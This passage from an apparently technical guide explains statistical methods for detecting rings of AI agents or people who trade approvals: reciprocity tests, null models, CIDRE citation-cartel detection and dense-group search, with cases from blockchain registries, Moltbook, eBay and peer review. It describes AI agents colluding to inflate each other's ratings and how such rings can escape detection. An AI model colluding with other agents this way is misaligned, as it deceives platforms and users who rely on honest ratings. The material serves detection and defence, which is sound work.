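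These possibilities make the percentages hard to interpret. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes limiting how much money such accounts can put at risk, describes the flagged raters as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". That description is better than "Sybils" until a second kind of evidence supports the link.

For some groups, Xiong and colleagues do have that evidence:

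- On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 raters that submitted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70.
- On Ethereum, nine raters with a common funder gave 90 ratings to just three agents. The reported share of repeats implies that all nine rated all three, more than three times each on average, and 89% of the scores were 100.
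- On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.

Unrelated exchange customers are very unlikely to behave like the 80 accounts on Base. But those accounts received their money through a smart contract, a route the shared-funder flag leaves out, so the flag can miss an obvious case as well as include innocent ones.

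One person operating many raters isn't an endorsement ring. The raters in these examples promote agents, but nothing in the evidence shows anyone endorsing the raters in return. To find that, an investigator would need to connect each rater to the agents its operator owns and see who rated those agents. Xiong and colleagues propose something similar, which is to extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account that shares the owner's funding source.

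The flagged ratings didn't always raise scores, either. Among agents that had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. These numbers are rough because the ratings use mixed scales, but they aren't evidence that inflation was the main effect on BNB Smart Chain or Base.

Conference organisers face a similar problem with people. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports 94 fake reviewer profiles. In a typical case, a dishonest researcher signed up under another researcher's name, passed the organisers' check of seniority and publications, and tried to get assigned to review their own papers. If they succeeded, they gave those papers favourable reviews. All 94 profiles had a verified email address, which proved only that somebody controlled the mailbox.

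A platform that runs its own accounts has payment cards, access keys and login records, which are better evidence of who operates an account than a public blockchain provides. The platform should store each link between accounts separately, with its type and date, instead of a single conclusion about who operates them. An investigator can then group accounts by shared payment cards alone, add weaker links such as a common funder, and see whether a suspected ring depends on the weaker links.

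### Votes that carry little information

Moltbook has far more activity than the ERC-8004 registries, but its public records are even less useful for finding a ring. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. The posts had 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so 0.6% of votes on posts were downvotes. The paper gives 10–20% as the usual share on Reddit, a similar forum for people. The comments had 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

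When almost every vote is positive, upvotes between members of a group are weak evidence of a ring. If honest voters upvote 85% of the time, the chance that 100 votes within a group are all upvotes is below one in ten million. At Moltbook's rate of 99.4%, it's about 54%, so even unanimous upvotes would look normal. Missing votes don't help much, because an agent that didn't vote may have disliked the post, ignored it or never seen it.

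The votes also have little to do with the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a post's upvotes and its length. Most agents on Moltbook fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out. They largely ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. Changing the checklist can therefore alter the voting of thousands of agents at once, which could easily be mistaken for coordination, so a log should record each agent's instructions along with its model.

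Both teams measured low reciprocity on Moltbook, in comments and replies rather than votes. Price and colleagues drew an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post and found that 1.0% of arrows were matched by one in the other direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3% over the longer period, compared with 22–60% on platforms for people. The 1.0% figure is probably a little low because the site's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so some arrows were missing for the most popular posts.

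Even at 1.0%, mutual commenting was about 18 times as common as expected by chance. The graph has about 109,000 arrows among 14,067 accounts, so if the arrows were placed at random, only about 0.055% would be matched by an arrow going back. Very active accounts would explain some of the difference, and none of it shows that agents were trading anything.

Nobody outside the company can test directly for vote trading, because the public interface shows how many votes a post received but not who cast them. The agents' operators are also unknown. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, warn that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people posing as agents.

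An operator who can see voter identities might find rings more easily in votes on comments than in votes on posts. Few comments receive any upvotes, so two agents who regularly upvoted each other's comments would stand out, provided the log also recorded which other comments they had read. For posts, the operator would need to change how voting works, for example by asking agents to vote yes or no on work that the platform assigns them to review.

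## Testing whether favours are returned more often than chance

A log that records who judged whom lets an investigator count the approvals that went both ways and compare the count with what luck would produce. The test has five steps:

1. Count the approvals, and count how many of them are reciprocated.
2. Choose a null model in which nobody returns favours.
3. Generate many artificial sets of ratings from the null model and repeat the count on each.
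4. Calculate the p-value from the share of artificial sets with at least as many reciprocated approvals as the real ratings.
5. Lower the threshold for suspicion according to how many pairs or groups the investigator tested.

### Forty mutual pairs

Suppose that 80 of the 432 approvals in one month on the invented platform are reciprocated, which makes 40 mutual pairs. Reciprocity is then r = 80/432 = 0.185. With the graph's density of a = 0.122, the corrected measure of Garlaschelli and Loffredo comes to

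ρ = (r − a)/(1 − a) = (0.185 − 0.122)/(1 − 0.122) = 0.072.

Scattering 432 arrows at random would produce about 26 mutual pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Only two or three months in a thousand would have 40 or more.

On this platform, ρ can't go much higher than 0.072. Random assignment makes only about 1,770 × (12/59)² ≈ 73 pairs of agents judge each other in a month. Those pairs exchange 146 verdicts, of which about 88 are approvals. If all 88 were returned, ρ would be only 0.093, so 0.072 means that agents returned most of the approvals they could have returned. A platform that never let two agents judge each other in the same month would have r = 0 and ρ = −a/(1 − a) = −0.139, but that wouldn't be evidence of honesty, because no agent would have had the chance to return an approval.

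The ring of five from the earlier example could not have caused this result. Its members judge each other in about 0.41 pairs a month, and honest agents would have approved each other in 36% of those pairs anyway, so the ring adds only about 0.26 mutual pairs a month. Random variation is 4.5 pairs a month, so that excess would take almost a century to reach two standard deviations. Reciprocity across a whole platform can reveal a widespread habit of returning favours, but finding one small ring requires looking at particular pairs or groups.

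### Generous raters and popular agents

Scattering arrows at random is a poor null model when agents differ. Suppose that agents on a similar platform can judge as much work as they like, and that 30 busy agents both give and receive more approvals than 30 quiet ones. In a given month, a busy agent approves any other busy agent with probability 27.5%, and a quiet agent approves any other quiet agent with probability 3.1%. Between a busy and a quiet agent, the probability is 9.2% in either direction. Nobody pays attention to the approvals it received. The expected totals are

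870 × 0.275 + 1,800 × 0.092 + 870 × 0.031 ≈ 432 approvals

and

870 × 0.275² + 1,800 × 0.092² + 870 × 0.031² ≈ 82 reciprocated approvals.

The honest agents in this example therefore produce as much reciprocity as the suspicious month did. The excess appears because the same agents are generous and popular, so they often approve each other by chance. If generosity were unrelated to popularity, the expected reciprocity would stay close to 0.122.

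Random assignment limits the problem because every agent judges the same amount of work. Suppose half of the agents on the original platform are lenient and also produce good work, and that approval rates are 94% within that half, 34% within the other half and 56% between the two halves. The expected number of reciprocated approvals is then about 59, compared with 53 if all agents were identical.

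A fair null model keeps fixed the number of approvals each rater gave and each agent received, and varies only who gave them to whom. For AI agents, it should also keep these totals fixed within each period between instruction changes, because a change like the one to Moltbook's checklist can make all agents vote more at the same time.

If ring members get most of their approvals from each other, a null model that keeps each agent's approval totals will count them as popular and overestimate how much mutual approval would occur among them by chance. This makes the test less likely to flag honest agents, but also less likely to detect the ring.

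### Shuffling the ratings

An analyst can build such a null model by swapping arrows. Each swap takes two arrows at random and exchanges their ends:

```
before    A → B     C → D
after     A → D     C → B
```

After the swap, A and C still give one approval each, and B and D still receive one each. The analyst skips any swap that would make an agent approve itself or create a second copy of an arrow. After many swaps, each agent still gives and receives as many approvals as before, but any tendency to return favours has gone. The analyst then counts the reciprocated arrows and repeats the process perhaps 999 times to get a p-value.

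Swaps alone can't reach every graph with the right totals, as *Unbiased degree-preserving randomisation of directed binary networks* (2011) explains. In the cycle A → B → C → A, for instance, any swap would make an agent approve itself, so swaps can never produce the reversed cycle, which has the same totals. Adding a move that reverses such cycles solves this. Some graphs also allow more swaps than others, so an uncorrected procedure will visit them too often. The paper derives a correction that lets the analyst choose how often each graph should appear.

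When a platform assigns the work to be judged, the analyst can shuffle the verdicts and leave the assignments fixed, since moving an arrow from A → B to A → D makes no sense if the platform never asked A to judge D. Suppose A approved B's work and rejected D's, while C rejected B's and approved D's. Reversing all four verdicts preserves the number of approvals each agent gave and received. When agents judge few of the same peers, such sets of four verdicts may be too rare to shuffle the data well. The analyst can instead estimate an approval probability for each pair of rater and agent, and use these probabilities to generate new verdicts for the same assignments.

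Using the actual assignments also removes the effect of chance variation in how many pairs judge each other. The expected count of 26 mutual approvals assumes an average month, in which 73 pairs judge each other. If 90 pairs did so this month, honest agents would produce about 32 mutual approvals, and 40 would be less surprising.

### Models with a separate term for returned favours

Shuffling shows whether reciprocity is higher than expected but doesn't estimate how strongly one approval affects another. The p1 model, which Paul Holland and Samuel Leinhardt published in 1981, does this for approvals. Let x = 1 if agent i approved agent j, and y = 1 if j approved i. With the reciprocity term written as δ, the model is

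P(x, y) = K × exp[x(γ + αᵢ + βⱼ) + y(γ + αⱼ + βᵢ) + xyδ].

Here γ sets how common approvals are overall, α is an agent's generosity, β is its popularity, and K makes the four probabilities add up to 1. Only δ links the two verdicts. j's approval of i multiplies the odds that i approves j by e^δ. If i would approve j 60% of the time without j's approval, its odds are 1.5 to 1. With e^δ = 2, j's approval raises them to 3 to 1, and i approves j 75% of the time.

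Testing whether δ is zero turned out to be hard. The model has two unknowns for every agent, so adding more agents also adds more to estimate, and the usual statistical guarantees don't apply. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) concluded that there was "no simple way" to test it. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal estimators and tests for reciprocal effects*, found one by counting certain patterns among four agents. One of their comparisons uses these two:

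```
pattern 1    A ⇄ B     D → C      (no arrows between B and C, or D and A)
pattern 2    D → A → B → C        (no arrows between C and D)
```

In both patterns, A and B each give and receive one approval, C receives one, and D gives one. Generosity and popularity therefore affect the two patterns equally, and the only difference is that the first has a mutual pair. Feng and colleagues prove that the expected count of the first pattern divided by that of the second is exactly e^δ. If a network contained 300 of the first and 200 of the second, the estimate of e^δ would be 300/200 = 1.5. They also show that in large networks their test statistic follows a standard normal distribution when δ has the value being tested, so an analyst can get a p-value without shuffling.

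The method suits a platform where agents choose whom to approve. If the platform assigns the work, most missing arrows mean only that one agent was never asked to review the other, and the p1 model doesn't distinguish these from rejections. A single δ also averages over all pairs, so it hides a small ring just as ρ does. *Algebraic statistics for a directed random graph model with reciprocation* (2009) allows a separate reciprocity term for each pair, but one month's graph contains only one observation of each pair, which is far too little data to estimate all the terms.

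For scores on a scale, analysts use the social relations model. It treats A's score for B as the sum of an overall average, A's generosity, B's popularity and a remainder specific to A's rating of B. Suppose the average is 6 out of 10, A usually gives one point more than others, and B usually receives one point more. The model expects A to give B an 8, so a 9.5 leaves a remainder of +1.5. If B's score for A also has a positive remainder, the two favour each other more than their generosity and popularity predict. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) calls the correlation between the two remainders across all pairs dyadic reciprocity.

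In the standard design for this model, everyone rates everyone. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) adapts the model to counts, such as eight approvals out of ten opportunities, and notes that an analyst can leave out pairs who never met. It also lets reciprocity vary with a measured condition, so an operator could check whether agents return more favours when they can see who approved them. This version can't produce a negative correlation, so it would miss agents that mark down whoever favours them.

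Estimates from these models depend on what else the analyst includes. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026), a study of help given within and between households, found much less reciprocity in models that used only one person's report of each act of help. This is consistent with reporting errors hiding some of the reciprocity. Random variation in a language model's scores could hide traded favours in a similar way, though averaging repeated scores would help. The paper also warns that the correlations can change size and even sign once a model accounts for characteristics such as kinship. Among AI raters, a shared underlying model is an obvious characteristic to account for.

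### The price of searching

These tests require stronger evidence when nobody has named the suspects. Suppose someone reports five particular agents, and over four months the platform assigns 16 verdicts in which members of that group judge each other. If honest agents approve independently 60% of the time, the probability that all 16 verdicts are approvals is 0.6¹⁶ ≈ 0.0003. Seeing 16 approvals would therefore be strong evidence against the null model.

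If the investigator found the group by searching, the same 16 approvals are almost no evidence of a ring. If every possible group of five had 16 verdicts, about 5,461,512 × 0.0003 ≈ 1,500 groups would have a perfect record by chance. The groups overlap heavily, so the perfect records would cluster, but the expected number is the same.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, the investigator flags a group of five only if its p-value is below 0.05/5,461,512, or about one in 109 million. Even a group with no rejections needs 37 approvals to meet this threshold, since 0.6³⁷ × 5,461,512 ≈ 0.03. At about four verdicts a month inside any group, collecting them takes nine months, compared with about a month and a half for a named group at a threshold of 0.05.

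If the size of the ring is unknown, searching all groups of three to six agents raises the number of approvals needed only from 37 to 41. The number of tests rises about tenfold, to 56 million, but each further approval multiplies the probability of getting them all by chance by 0.6. There are only 1,770 pairs, so 21 approvals would be enough to detect a ring of two. However, a pair exchanges only about 0.4 verdicts a month, so collecting 21 would take more than four years.

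In this example, using the first few months to find suspects and later months to test them does not reduce the number of verdicts needed. After 16 verdicts there are still about 1,500 suspect groups, and testing them all on new data takes another 21 approvals each, for the same total of 37. Independent information does reduce the number. If payment records point to 12 groups whose members may share an operator, each group needs only 11 consecutive approvals, which takes less than three months.

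The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. With the formula given earlier, 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, however strange the group. A p-value of one in 109 million would take at least that many shuffles, so a wide search usually needs a formula for the tail of the distribution, or a null model for the most extreme group in the whole dataset.

These figures assume that:

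- honest raters approve every piece of work with the same 60% probability, independently of each other;
- ring members always approve each other and never leave the ring;
- every group of a given size has the same number of verdicts.

The first assumption matters most. If 20 of the 60 agents produce work that honest raters approve 80% of the time, a group of five drawn from them gets 37 approvals out of 37 with probability 0.8³⁷ ≈ 0.00026. Those 20 agents form 15,504 groups of five, so about four honest groups would pass a threshold meant to exclude nearly all of them. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this, because the null model still ignores how good the work is.

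### Vote trading among skating judges

Figure skating has produced evidence of vote trading among human judges. All the judges on a panel mark the same performance, so comparing each judge with the rest of the panel removes the effect of skating quality, much as the social relations model removes the effect of popularity. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) uses the sport's judging reform to study whether transparency reduces favouritism.

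His earlier work compared figure skating with ski jumping, where judges also favour their own country's athletes. In ski jumping, the other judges on the panel compensated for a colleague's national bias, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs. National favouritism therefore doesn't automatically spread to the rest of a panel, which makes the skating pattern harder to dismiss as ordinary patriotism. But blocs can also come from shared taste, and it is rarely possible to tell the two explanations apart from marks alone.

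Biased judges were less likely to get Olympic assignments in ski jumping but more likely to get them in figure skating. This fits how the judges were chosen, since a central body picked them in ski jumping and national federations picked them in skating. Both sports discarded extreme marks, and his analysis suggested that they discarded too many and that this may have encouraged vote trading in skating. A lone judge's inflated mark will probably be thrown out, but if several judges inflate their marks together, those marks are no longer extreme. A platform that uses a median or trimmed average to combine AI agents' scores could create the same incentive.

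### Feedback on eBay

The eBay study has much more data and separates reactions from shared opinions more clearly. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined 700,000 completed eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately.

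About 70% of traders left feedback. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. This calculation assumes that feedback was equally likely in every transaction. If each side had a 90% chance of leaving feedback in half the transactions and a 50% chance in the other half, independent decisions would give 53%, so differences between transactions could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

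The order of the ratings is better evidence. Bolton and colleagues measured agreement between the buyer's and seller's ratings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.348 when the buyer rated second and 0.884 when the seller did. Shared displeasure with a bad sale wouldn't by itself make the ratings agree so much more when the seller had already seen the buyer's. Sellers also reacted faster to criticism, giving a negative rating a median of 0.77 days after a buyer's negative rating, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

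Some buyers and sellers exchanged approval openly. Sellers commonly told buyers that they would leave positive feedback once the buyer had done so. Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of mutual feedback, but buyers who feared it could leave no feedback or wait for the seller to rate first. The number of negative ratings therefore understates the effect of retaliation.

To test the cause, the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students over 60 rounds. Sellers could deliver poor quality, but the software collected payment automatically, so buyers had no way to cheat. A seller's negative rating of a buyer could therefore only be retaliation. In one version, a trader who hadn't yet rated could respond after seeing the other's rating. In another, neither side saw the other's rating until both had made their choice.

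| | Ratings visible | Ratings hidden until both had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.680 | 0.411 |
| Buyers who left feedback | about 80% | 68% |
| Sellers who left feedback | about 60% | 34% |

Hiding the ratings made buyers more critical of mediocre quality, and a seller's past score better predicted the quality of the next delivery. The market also became 16% more efficient, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

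RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, made the same change in May 2005. The correlation between the ratings that the two sides gave each other fell from an average of 0.62 in the 15 months before to 0.21 in the 21 months after. Average ratings hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the effect. The evidence from MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, is mixed. It also hid ratings at first, and buyers there gave problematic ratings in 18.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% on the American site. But when both sides left feedback, their ratings agreed about as closely as elsewhere (0.785, compared with 0.720 in the United States). Differences in delivery, payment or local custom might explain some of this.

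eBay itself chose another solution. It kept the visible ratings and added detailed ones that only buyers could give and that sellers saw only as averages. This produced a revealing comparison among buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings. When such a buyer also left a negative visible rating, the seller responded with a negative one 46.8% of the time. When the buyer left a positive visible rating, the seller did so 0.4% of the time. Sellers were evidently reacting to the rating they could see and not to the bad sale itself.

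A platform for AI agents could copy the hidden design by sealing verdicts until both sides have submitted them. It could also run a test that eBay couldn't, by giving two copies of the same agent the same work, with the partner's earlier approval in only one copy's memory. If that copy approves more often over many trials, the agent is returning favours. Neither method will detect agents that agreed beforehand to approve each other, because they already know what the other's verdict will be. Some correlation remained in the laboratory even when the traders couldn't see each other's ratings, and a pact would also produce correlated ratings. If sealed verdicts later become public, agents can also return a favour in the next round.

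## Finding groups that over-cite each other

Counting reciprocated endorsements misses cycles, as well as groups in which some members only give endorsements and others only receive them. Researchers who study academic journals have a method that looks for both patterns in records of who cites whom.

A citation cartel is a group of journals or authors that cite each other to raise their citation counts. *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks* (Fister, Fister and Perc, 2016) traces the idea to a 1999 essay by Franck about editors and journals working together for mutual benefit.

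### What a cartel gains

For a journal, the reward is a higher impact factor, which the company Clarivate publishes each June in its Journal Citation Reports (JCR). Information Today's *Clarivate will stop counting citations to retracted articles in JIF* gives the formula:

impact factor = (this year's citations to the journal's papers from the previous two years) / (citable papers it published in those two years).

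A journal with 100 such papers and 150 citations has an impact factor of 1.5. One review article in another journal that cites 50 of the papers raises it to 2.0. In a case that attracted attention in 2011, two papers in other journals raised one journal's impact factor by 25%. A higher impact factor is valuable because it influences hiring, funding and where researchers send their papers. A journal could also cite itself, but that is easier to spot because it involves only one journal. Authors have a similar motive because employers also count their citations.

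Like an endorsement, a citation raises the standing of the cited work, but few citations are praise. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label about two million citations by purpose. The model labeled 57% as background, 37% as references to a method and 1% as support.

Citations are also public, so both partners and outsiders can check whether a favour was returned. Each favour takes as long as publishing a paper. Nobody assigns citations, so a journal can cite nearly anything already published, and leaving a paper out doesn't mean rejecting it. An investigator therefore can't calculate an approval rate and has to estimate how often one journal would normally cite another.

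### How CIDRE works

Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, make that estimate from each journal's size and research community. Their method, CIDRE (short for "citation donors and recipients"), has six steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each journal to each journal it cites, and count the citations that enter the impact factor that year.
2. Sort the journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly match research fields.
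3. Calculate how many citations to expect on each arrow, given the two journals' sizes and blocks.
4. Keep only the arrows with far more citations than expected.
5. Score each journal as a donor and as a recipient of the citations on those arrows, and remove journals that score low on both. Recalculate the scores and repeat until no more journals drop out.
6. Split the remaining journals into connected groups, and discard any group with fewer than 50 citations between its members.

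The null model in steps 2 and 3 is a degree-corrected stochastic block model. It expects the number of citations from journal i to journal j to be

λ = (citations from i's block to j's block) × (i's share of all citations its block gives) × (j's share of all citations its block receives).

If chemistry journals cite materials journals 10,000 times a year, journal i makes 2% of the chemistry block's citations, and journal j receives 1% of the materials block's, then the expected number of citations from i to j is λ = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. CIDRE calculates the p-value of the actual number from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. It raises any λ below 1 to 1, so that a single unexpected citation doesn't look excessive. For i's citations to j to count as excessive, more than half of them must also be to papers from the last two years.

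Because there are so many arrows, CIDRE applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values of all M arrows, finds the largest ℓ for which the ℓth smallest p-value is no greater than 0.01ℓ/M, and keeps the ℓ arrows with the smallest p-values. This is meant to limit false alarms to at most about 1% of the kept arrows. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it is meant to prevent any false alarms.

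The scores in step 5 are

donor score = (citations the journal gives to group members on kept arrows) / (all citations it gives)

recipient score = (citations it receives from group members on kept arrows) / (all citations it receives).

A journal stays if either score is at least 0.15.

### Three journals in a cycle

In this invented example, journals A, B and C belong to a field whose journals cite only each other, 40,000 times a year in total. Each of the three gives 200 citations and receives 200, including these:

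```
A → B  24        B → C  40        C → A  40
```

The null model expects 40,000 × (200/40,000) × (200/40,000) = 1 citation on each arrow, so CIDRE keeps all three arrows.

| Journal | Donor score | Recipient score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24/200 = 0.12 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| B | 40/200 = 0.20 | 24/200 = 0.12 |
| C | 40/200 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |

Each of the three journals has at least one score above 0.15, and the group contains 104 citations, so CIDRE flags all three even though reciprocity within the group is zero.

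Suppose instead that C gives and receives 2,000 citations, with everything else unchanged. The null model now expects 10 citations on each arrow to or from C, and 40 is still far too many to be chance. But both of C's scores fall to 40/2,000 = 0.02, so CIDRE removes it. A then has no citations from the group, which leaves it with a recipient score of 0 and a donor score of 0.12, so CIDRE removes A too. B is removed in the same way. The three journals exchange as many citations as before, but CIDRE no longer detects the group because C is large.

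An earlier, much simpler method by Fister and colleagues flagged two authors as a suspected cartel when their citations of each other exceeded ten. A fixed count doesn't account for how much the two publish or how small their field is, and it can't find a cycle. The researchers tested the method only on an artificial network, and warned that declaring two real authors a cartel would be "very dangerous".

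### Testing CIDRE on suspended journals

Kojaku and colleagues tested CIDRE on real cases instead of injected rings, using journals that Clarivate had suspended from JCR for "citation stacking", meaning excessive citations between journals. Clarivate had suspended 46 pairs by 2019. They merged pairs that shared a journal, which left 22 groups, and ran CIDRE on citations among 48,821 journals. They counted a suspended group as found if at least two of its journals were in a CIDRE group and made up at least half of it.

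CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups, ten of them earlier than JCR did. It flagged seven groups in two or more of the years before their suspension. According to the abstract, CIDRE caught more than half by the year of suspension, but a figure caption puts the number at 11, which is exactly half. Three standard algorithms for finding communities matched none of the 22, even when the researchers restricted two of the algorithms to small communities.

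CIDRE missed some groups because of gaps in the data. In one case, the excessive citations came from two papers that were missing from the database because the journals had later retracted them. When the researchers put the papers back, CIDRE found the group. For the same reason, a rating platform should keep the ratings of deleted work and closed accounts.

CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that Clarivate had not suspended, out of 184 it found between 2010 and 2019. If the suspended groups were the only cartels, its precision would be 25/184, or about 14%. Some of the 159 have innocent explanations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and one year's list supplied more than half of the impact factor of each of seven literature journals. Others look more suspicious. Two surgery journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third journal. The guideline's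 author was an editor at the third journal and at one of the other two. A new version of the guideline started to count towards the impact factor just as the old one stopped.

In 93 of the 159 groups, one paper or one author supplied more than 20% of the citations within the group. A flag on a group of journals may therefore reflect one person's behaviour, and others at the journals may know nothing about it.

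### Why a suspension doesn't prove a cartel

When Clarivate suspends journals, it doesn't accuse them of cheating. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024), "We do not presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing." Journals in small fields may be especially likely to be suspended, since they have few other journals to cite. In 2018, Phil Davis argued on The Scholarly Kitchen that the suspension of three economic history journals revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation.

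The number of suspensions also depends on how many journals Clarivate covers. It rose from four in 2023 to 17 in 2024, partly because JCR had added 7,200 journals. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. The four form two pairs. In one, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and in the other, the citing journal supplied 17%. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Clarivate defines stacking as journals citing each other at an unusually high rate, but the figures for both pairs show citations in only one direction.

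Another weakness is that Kojaku and colleagues tested CIDRE on the same cases they had used to set its threshold. They chose 0.15 because every recipient that JCR had suspended got at least 15% of its citations from its donors. The result therefore partly measures how well two similar rules agree.

### A second test, with worse results

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran CIDRE on a different database and on later suspensions. CIDRE found none of 15 pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018–2023. The database lacked some donors' reference lists, but CIDRE also missed two pairs with good data, for the same reason as in the second version of the three-journal example. *Optik* cited the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* so often that the recipient score was 0.83, but those citations were a small part of *Optik*'s outgoing citations,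 and its donor score was 0.057. CIDRE removed *Optik*, and the recipient's score fell to zero.

Lowering the threshold for donors didn't help. It kept so many large journals that separate groups merged, and at a threshold of 0.01 the largest group had 3,056 members. Mohasel Arjomandi instead dropped the grouping step and flagged any journal that received at least 50 citations on excessive arrows, provided they made up at least 15% of its incoming citations. He compared this with two alternatives on 28 journals suspended for stacking, leaving out two that he had used to design the rule:

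| Rule | Suspended journals flagged | All journals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive citations, null model with blocks | 10 of 28 | 3.4% |
| Excessive citations, null model without blocks | 14 of 28 | 11.6% |
| Largest donor gives at least 15% and 50 citations | 7 of 28 | 3.0% |

Accounting for communities removed about 70% of the flags but lost four of the 14 suspended journals, which is worthwhile if someone has to investigate each flag. The simple rule in the last row did nearly as well, and with only 28 cases the difference between seven and ten could be chance, so a platform could reasonably start with it.

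The block model also gave different results on different runs. Six fits of the same network produced between 2,131 and 2,912 blocks, and the sets of flagged journals overlapped by a median of 62%. When Mohasel Arjomandi kept only the journals flagged in all seven of his fits, the share of all journals flagged fell to 2.3%, but one suspended journal dropped out of the flagged set. He also checked his earlier flags against Clarivate's newest lists and found that he had flagged one of the six newly suspended journals he could test. Those lists named eight journals for stacking across 2025 and 2026, four of them in 2026.

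One-way favours also occur among authors. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, compared 9,431 authors who publish mostly in low-impact journals with equally productive authors in high-impact ones. The low-impact authors' reciprocity rate was 4.7 times as high, though only 0.42%. But in the largest suspicious group, which had 23 members, authors at the edge cited a few central authors and got few citations back. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) identified 240 groups of authors whose papers had identical reference lists, and suggests that anyone cited in those lists could be buying citations. Payment would explain why the cited authors don't need to cite back.

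### Using the scores on AI raters

Donor and recipient scores can be calculated from approvals as easily as from citations, but whether they reveal a ring depends on how the platform distributes work. On the invented platform with 60 agents and random assignment, a member of the ring of five gives about 7.5 approvals a month, about 0.8 of them to partners. Its donor score would average at most 0.8/7.5 ≈ 0.11, below the threshold. The arrows wouldn't look excessive either, because a member judges a given partner only about 2.4 times a year and approves every time, while an honest rater would approve about 1.5 times.

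If agents can choose whom to judge, the same ring is easy to find. Suppose each member judges all four partners and eight outsiders every month. Each member's donor score is then 4/8.8 ≈ 0.45. Over a year, a member approves each partner 12 times, compared with fewer than three times under a null model without blocks.

Blocks can hide this ring again. Because the five approve each other so often, the fitting step might put them in a block of their own. Their 240 approvals of each other would then be normal for that block, and the expected number from each member to each partner under the null model would be 240 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 9.6. Twelve or more would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The same problem arises when a ring includes every agent in a specialism, such as all those that check Finnish contracts. An operator can reduce the risk by defining communities from the type of work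 the agents do, without using the ratings, but that won't expose a ring that includes all the specialists.

An AI agent can also judge thousands of pieces of work a day, so it could support a partner with a tiny fraction of its approvals, as *Optik* did with its citations. Operators should therefore look at recipient scores separately. A high recipient score shows that an agent gets much of its standing from a few raters, but not what those raters got in return, which may be a payment or a favour that the ratings don't record.

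## Searching for dense groups, and how this failed on conference bids

In 2021, Littman described a ring at an artificial intelligence conference that he chose not to name. Its members hid their conflicts of interest, asked to review each other's papers, and wrote very positive reviews of the ones they were assigned. They occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some temporarily changed their names on the conference website while reviewers discussed a paper, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak work.

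Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers bid on submissions by marking the ones they would like to review. Software then usually combines the bids with a score for how closely each paper's text matches each reviewer's past work, and looks for the assignment with the highest total score that keeps within workload limits and avoids declared conflicts of interest.

A ring's bids are on record before anyone writes a review, and Jecmen and colleagues note that real investigations often begin with the bids. According to *CABAL*, the AI conference AAAI reported evidence during its 2027 review cycle that reviewers were coordinating outside the platform to be assigned each other's papers.

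If ten colluders all bid on each other's papers, the graph of bids contains all 90 possible arrows between them. For decades, computer scientists have studied how to find such dense groups, and they have used the methods to catch fake followers and fake product reviews. One could reasonably expect the same methods to find reviewer rings.

### Scoring a group

A conference with 398 authors who also review has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ possible groups of ten, too many to check. Search methods therefore define a score for groups and use a shortcut to find one that scores well. Because the size of the ring is unknown, the choice of score determines whether a small group with every possible arrow counts as more suspicious than a large group with half of its possible arrows.

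**Densest subgraph** is the oldest of these scores. For a group S of k agents with e arrows between them, it is

f(S) = e/k,

the number of arrows per agent. A complete ring of ten scores 90/10 = 9.

**Quasi-clique** methods look for groups that are nearly complete. They use the edge surplus

f(S) = e − αk(k − 1),

where k(k − 1) is the number of possible arrows. The second term is the number of arrows the group would have if each possible arrow were present with probability α. With the usual α = 1/3, a complete ring of ten has a surplus of 90 − 30 = 60.

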